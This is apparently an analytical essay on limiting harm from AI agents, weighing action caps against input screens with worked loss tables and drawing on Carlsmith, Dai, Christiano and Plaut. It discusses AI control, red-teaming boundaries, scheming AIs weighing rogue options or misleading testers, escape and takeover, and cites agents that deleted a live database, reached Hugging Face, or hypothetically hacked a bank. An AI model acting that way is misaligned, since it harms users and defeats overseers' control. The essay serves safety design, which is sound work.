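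Some results depend less on the particular numbers. Even a perfect screen would leave an expected loss of $990,000, because the agent sometimes fails in familiar tasks. With the leaky cap, about 95% of the expected loss comes from the 1% of harmful acts that escape the cap. A developer would therefore gain much more from finding out how those acts escape than from lowering the cap from $500 to $100.

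The screen is also more valuable when the cap leaks. With a perfect cap, adding the screen saves $4,500, which may be less than the cost of having people handle 900 tasks. If 1% of harmful acts escape the cap, the screen saves about $94,000.

The shakiest number is the harm rate in novel tasks, since nobody has tested the agent on them. Here is what happens if the developer's estimate is too low by a factor of ten:

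| Limits | Expected loss at 1 in 100 | Expected loss at 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10.99 million | $100.99 million |
| Screen | $1.99 million | $10.99 million |
| Cap | $5,495 | $50,495 |
| Both | $995 | $5,495 |

Misjudging the agent costs an extra $9 million with the screen alone, but only $45,000 with the cap alone. A cap can replace trust in the sense that the developer can badly misjudge the agent and still have a roughly correct estimate of the loss.

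The cap's guarantee is weaker than its expected loss suggests, though. If the agent did something harmful in every task, the losses would total 100,000 × $500 = $50 million, more than the expected loss with no limits. A developer who doesn't trust the agent therefore also needs a limit on total losses, like the shop's separate refund account.

### Which situations need trust?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) connects the two limits in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He calls an input dangerous if it gives the AI options for rogue behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or taking over the world. The AI has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually encounters, and what it would do on other inputs doesn't matter for safety.

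Carlsmith was arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that AIs trained with current methods will have strange, inhuman drives that lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith agrees that the drives may be strange, but he compares such AIs to image classifiers. A classifier can be fooled by altered pictures that would fool no human, yet it may still be reliable enough for real use, even on pictures unlike its training data.

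His definition carries over to ordinary harm. Let H be the most harm the developer will accept from one action, and let A be the set of permitted actions. A situation is dangerous if at least one action in A would do more harm than H there. D(A) is the set of all such situations. The developer has to trust the agent only in the situations in D(A) that the agent encounters.

Removing actions shrinks D(A), while screening shrinks the set of situations that reach the agent. Suppose a customer's email contains the password to a supplier's account. This is dangerous if the agent has a web browser, but not if it can only look up orders and issue small refunds. If D(A) is empty, which is the case where M is at most H, the developer doesn't need to trust the agent at all.

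This is also why testing can't settle the matter for the remaining situations. In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith calls the central problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test an AI on inputs where failure is harmless, but they then have to rely on it in situations where failure could be catastrophic. They can't test it in those situations for real without taking the risk they are trying to rule out.

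He doesn't think this makes trust impossible. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one, and engineers landed people on the moon on the first attempt. But people know a great deal about friends and rockets, whereas AIs are harder to inspect and may be trying to mislead whoever tests them.

### When a more capable agent outgrows the limit

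Carlsmith also warns that safe inputs become scarcer as AIs become more capable, unless developers further restrict the AIs' options. An AI that is very good at manipulating people could be dangerous to talk to at any length. One that is very good at hacking could be dangerous to run on most existing computer systems.

In the notation above, A has to include everything the agent can bring about with its tools, and a more capable agent can bring about more with the same tools. The value of M that a developer worked out for last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's, even if the permissions haven't changed. For example, a less capable agent might never have found the flaw that let OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face.

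A sufficiently advanced AI might use strategies that people couldn't anticipate, or couldn't recognize as harmful even while watching. Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, considers this the main difficulty with restricting an AI's options.

A red team (people or AIs who play the attacker) can check a limit by trying to break it. The team should be about as capable as the agent, and the test environment should be as close to the real one as safety allows. If an escape would take five steps, Carlsmith suggests letting the red team attempt each step separately, so that no success leads to a real escape. The shop could do this on a small scale by testing whether an attacker could get a card token out of the order database and, separately, whether the payment system would accept one from the agent's machine.

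A red team's failure to break through the boundary is limited evidence that the boundary holds, since the agent may find a route the team missed. The developer also has to repeat the test for each new model. Still, a red team can look for holes in a fixed boundary before deployment, whereas nobody can list the novel situations in which an agent might misbehave.

An imperfect limit may also deter an agent that is weighing whether to break the rules. In Carlsmith's account, such an AI compares its best rogue option with its best permitted one, and a lower chance of success makes the rogue option less attractive. This could matter a lot for a scheming AI, but it doesn't help with honest mistakes, such as the deletion of the PocketOS database, because an agent that thinks it is fixing a test system has no reason to be deterred.

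### Are narrow tasks safe?

A common suggestion is to use agents only for narrow tasks, where they can't go far wrong. An older debate shows that this is partly right but incomplete. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), by the computer engineer Wei Dai, responds to Christiano's proposal for training AI systems to be corrigible, which roughly means helpful to users while leaving them in control. A human overseer would teach the system but would see each task only in small pieces, so that no single input could manipulate them. In effect, the proposal strictly limits the situations the overseer encounters.

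Dai objected that people rely on knowledge they can't put into words and can use only when they see the whole task. A translator who gets a sentence in fragments can't use everything they know about the language. An overseer who sees only fragments of a request would read it too literally and wouldn't notice when it was ambiguous. In the discussion that followed, Dai gave the example of a user who asks an AI to make some money and finds that it has secretly hacked a bank, because it didn't know the user would consider that wrong.

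He concluded that an AI with a poor understanding of its user must either refuse every request that depends on that understanding or make many more mistakes than a human assistant would. Another participant in the discussion said that an AI doesn't have to generalize as a human would to be safe on a broad range of narrow tasks, such as playing Go, proving theorems and much of engineering. It does have to generalize that way on sufficiently open-ended tasks, unless someone can split them into narrow ones.

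The examples support a slightly different conclusion, that these systems are safe because of limits on their actions, however unusual the situations they encounter. A Go program can meet board positions that no human has ever seen, but it can only place a stone, so if it generalizes badly, it loses the game. A theorem prover is safe for a similar reason, since other software can check each proof. In both cases, the harm h(x, a) is low for every permitted action in every situation.

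In engineering, the PocketOS agent lacked that protection. Its job sounded narrow, but its access to live data made even a login error dangerous. Whether a task is narrow depends on what the agent can access, which is hard to tell from the job description.

Dai's objection also applies to the shop's request form. The form has fixed choices, so the widow can't explain that her husband has died. If she picks "changed my mind" instead of "other", her novel situation looks exactly like a familiar one to the agent. A filter that reads whole emails might detect the difference. Restricting what the agent reads can thus remove the information that would show a case needs a person.

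Christiano was less worried than Dai about misunderstandings of this kind. He argued that a system can often recognize a high-stakes decision without knowing which choice is right. For example, a binding agreement that restricts everything someone does in the future obviously has high stakes, even if only an expert could say whether it is a good one. The system could identify most such cases from simple considerations, such as whether an action is irreversible and how many resources it uses.

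The results for Claude Code's classifier fit this view fairly well, since in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier misjudged consent, not danger. A developer can therefore have the machine judge danger, which is easier, and a person judge consent, for example by requiring approval for every irreversible action, whatever the agent believes the user wanted. But this rule won't catch harm that looks minor, such as a polite refusal to the widow.

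### Caution needs a safe action

Plaut argues that because novelty is unavoidable, an agent should detect it and then act cautiously, by asking for help or falling back on something safe. In this report's terms, this is a situation limit in which the agent does its own screening, so the miss rate m depends on how well the agent recognizes its own ignorance.

His case for expecting novelty is strong, but the CoinRun tests showed that detecting it is the weak point. If the agent doesn't notice that a situation is new, it won't be cautious in it.

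Caution also depends on an action limit. When the agent is unsure and nobody is available to help, it needs at least one action that is acceptable in every situation it might be in. Plaut suggests doing nothing as one fallback, and some of his group's theoretical work assumes a fallback that never causes a catastrophe. The developer has to know the largest possible harm of that one action, just as the designer of a cap has to know M for the whole set.

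It is much easier to check that one fallback action is safe across situations than to check many actions. The refund agent's fallback could be to pass the email to staff without replying, which is fine unless the customer has just had an electric shock. For a robotaxi, stopping is usually acceptable, but a thousand stopped taxis can block an ambulance. An agent halfway through moving a database may have no safe way to stop, so its developer would have to build one, for example by keeping the old copy running until the new one is complete.

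Plaut and Carlsmith disagree less than it may appear. Plaut would define alignment by behaviour, so an agent that acts well in one situation is aligned in that situation, and the question is whether it will also act well in others. He notes that even an agent with a bad goal might act well if it had no opportunity to act badly. Carlsmith's proposal to remove options is meant to ensure that it has no such opportunity. The agent would then need caution for the dangerous situations that remain.

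### Does a useful agent need dangerous actions?

One objection is that capping harm may also cap usefulness. A refund agent can do its job with a €100 limit, but a company might want an agent to run its servers, negotiate contracts or manage a drug trial, and no one can do those jobs without the power to do serious damage. Carlsmith partly agrees. He writes that people will want AIs that pursue real-world results over years, and that an AI that refuses to break the law will find it harder to make money than one that doesn't.

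One reply is that the agent can do most of the work and leave the dangerous step to a person, such as by writing a contract for someone else to sign. This keeps much of the benefit but requires trusting the signer instead. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so a signature may not add much protection if the signer has many more documents to review.

Carlsmith replies that some AIs may be very useful and still possible to contain. He means systems around human level that couldn't overpower humanity given our precautions, but could greatly improve our ability to deal with more advanced AI, perhaps by monitoring other AIs for suspicious behaviour or doing safety research. He admits that even these systems might be much better than people at some things, and so might find strategies that people would miss.

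The worked example can make the objection more precise. Suppose 1% of the 100,000 tasks can't be done under the $500 cap, so the developer lifts the cap for those 1,000 tasks. How much this costs depends on which tasks they are:

| Tasks without the cap | Expected loss with no screen | Expected loss with the screen |
|---|---|---|
| A random 1% of all tasks | About $115,000 | About $21,000 |
| Exactly the 1,000 novel tasks | About $10 million | About $1 million |

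In the first row, the exceptions add as much risk as letting 1% of harmful acts past the cap. That may be acceptable for an agent that can do the whole job. In the second row, the cap achieves almost nothing because the agent has dangerous powers in the tasks where it is least reliable.

Unfortunately, real exceptions are probably closer to the second row. Her husband's death makes the widow's refund novel, and it is also why the refund needs an exception. Ordinary cases tend to fit ordinary permissions because people wrote the permissions with those cases in mind.

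This suggests pairing the two limits. An agent can face a wide range of situations if all its permitted actions are harmless, and it can have dangerous powers in a few situations that people have tested thoroughly. For example, the shop could let the agent answer any email with a stock acknowledgement, issue refunds of up to €100 on recent orders, and pay larger sums only in a product recall where staff have already approved the customers and amounts. People would handle cases that are both unusual and high-stakes.

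Leaving exceptions to a person works as long as there are few of them. A shop, for example, might get two refunds a month that can't go to the original card. But when an agent repairs outages on a company's live servers, each outage is a little different, the repair often requires access that could break something else, and customers can't wait until morning. An engineer at Gusto still checks every action himself in this kind of work, which limits how much time an agent can save him.

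If the company wants the agent to do such repairs alone, neither limit can replace trust in how it generalizes. Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion about superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at every cognitive task. Making such a system safe by withholding abilities would mean giving up on superintelligence, and people probably couldn't seal off its environment without help from other AIs they trust. He thinks restricting options is most promising for earlier systems, and that by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, they will probably need a mature science of controlling AIs' motivations.
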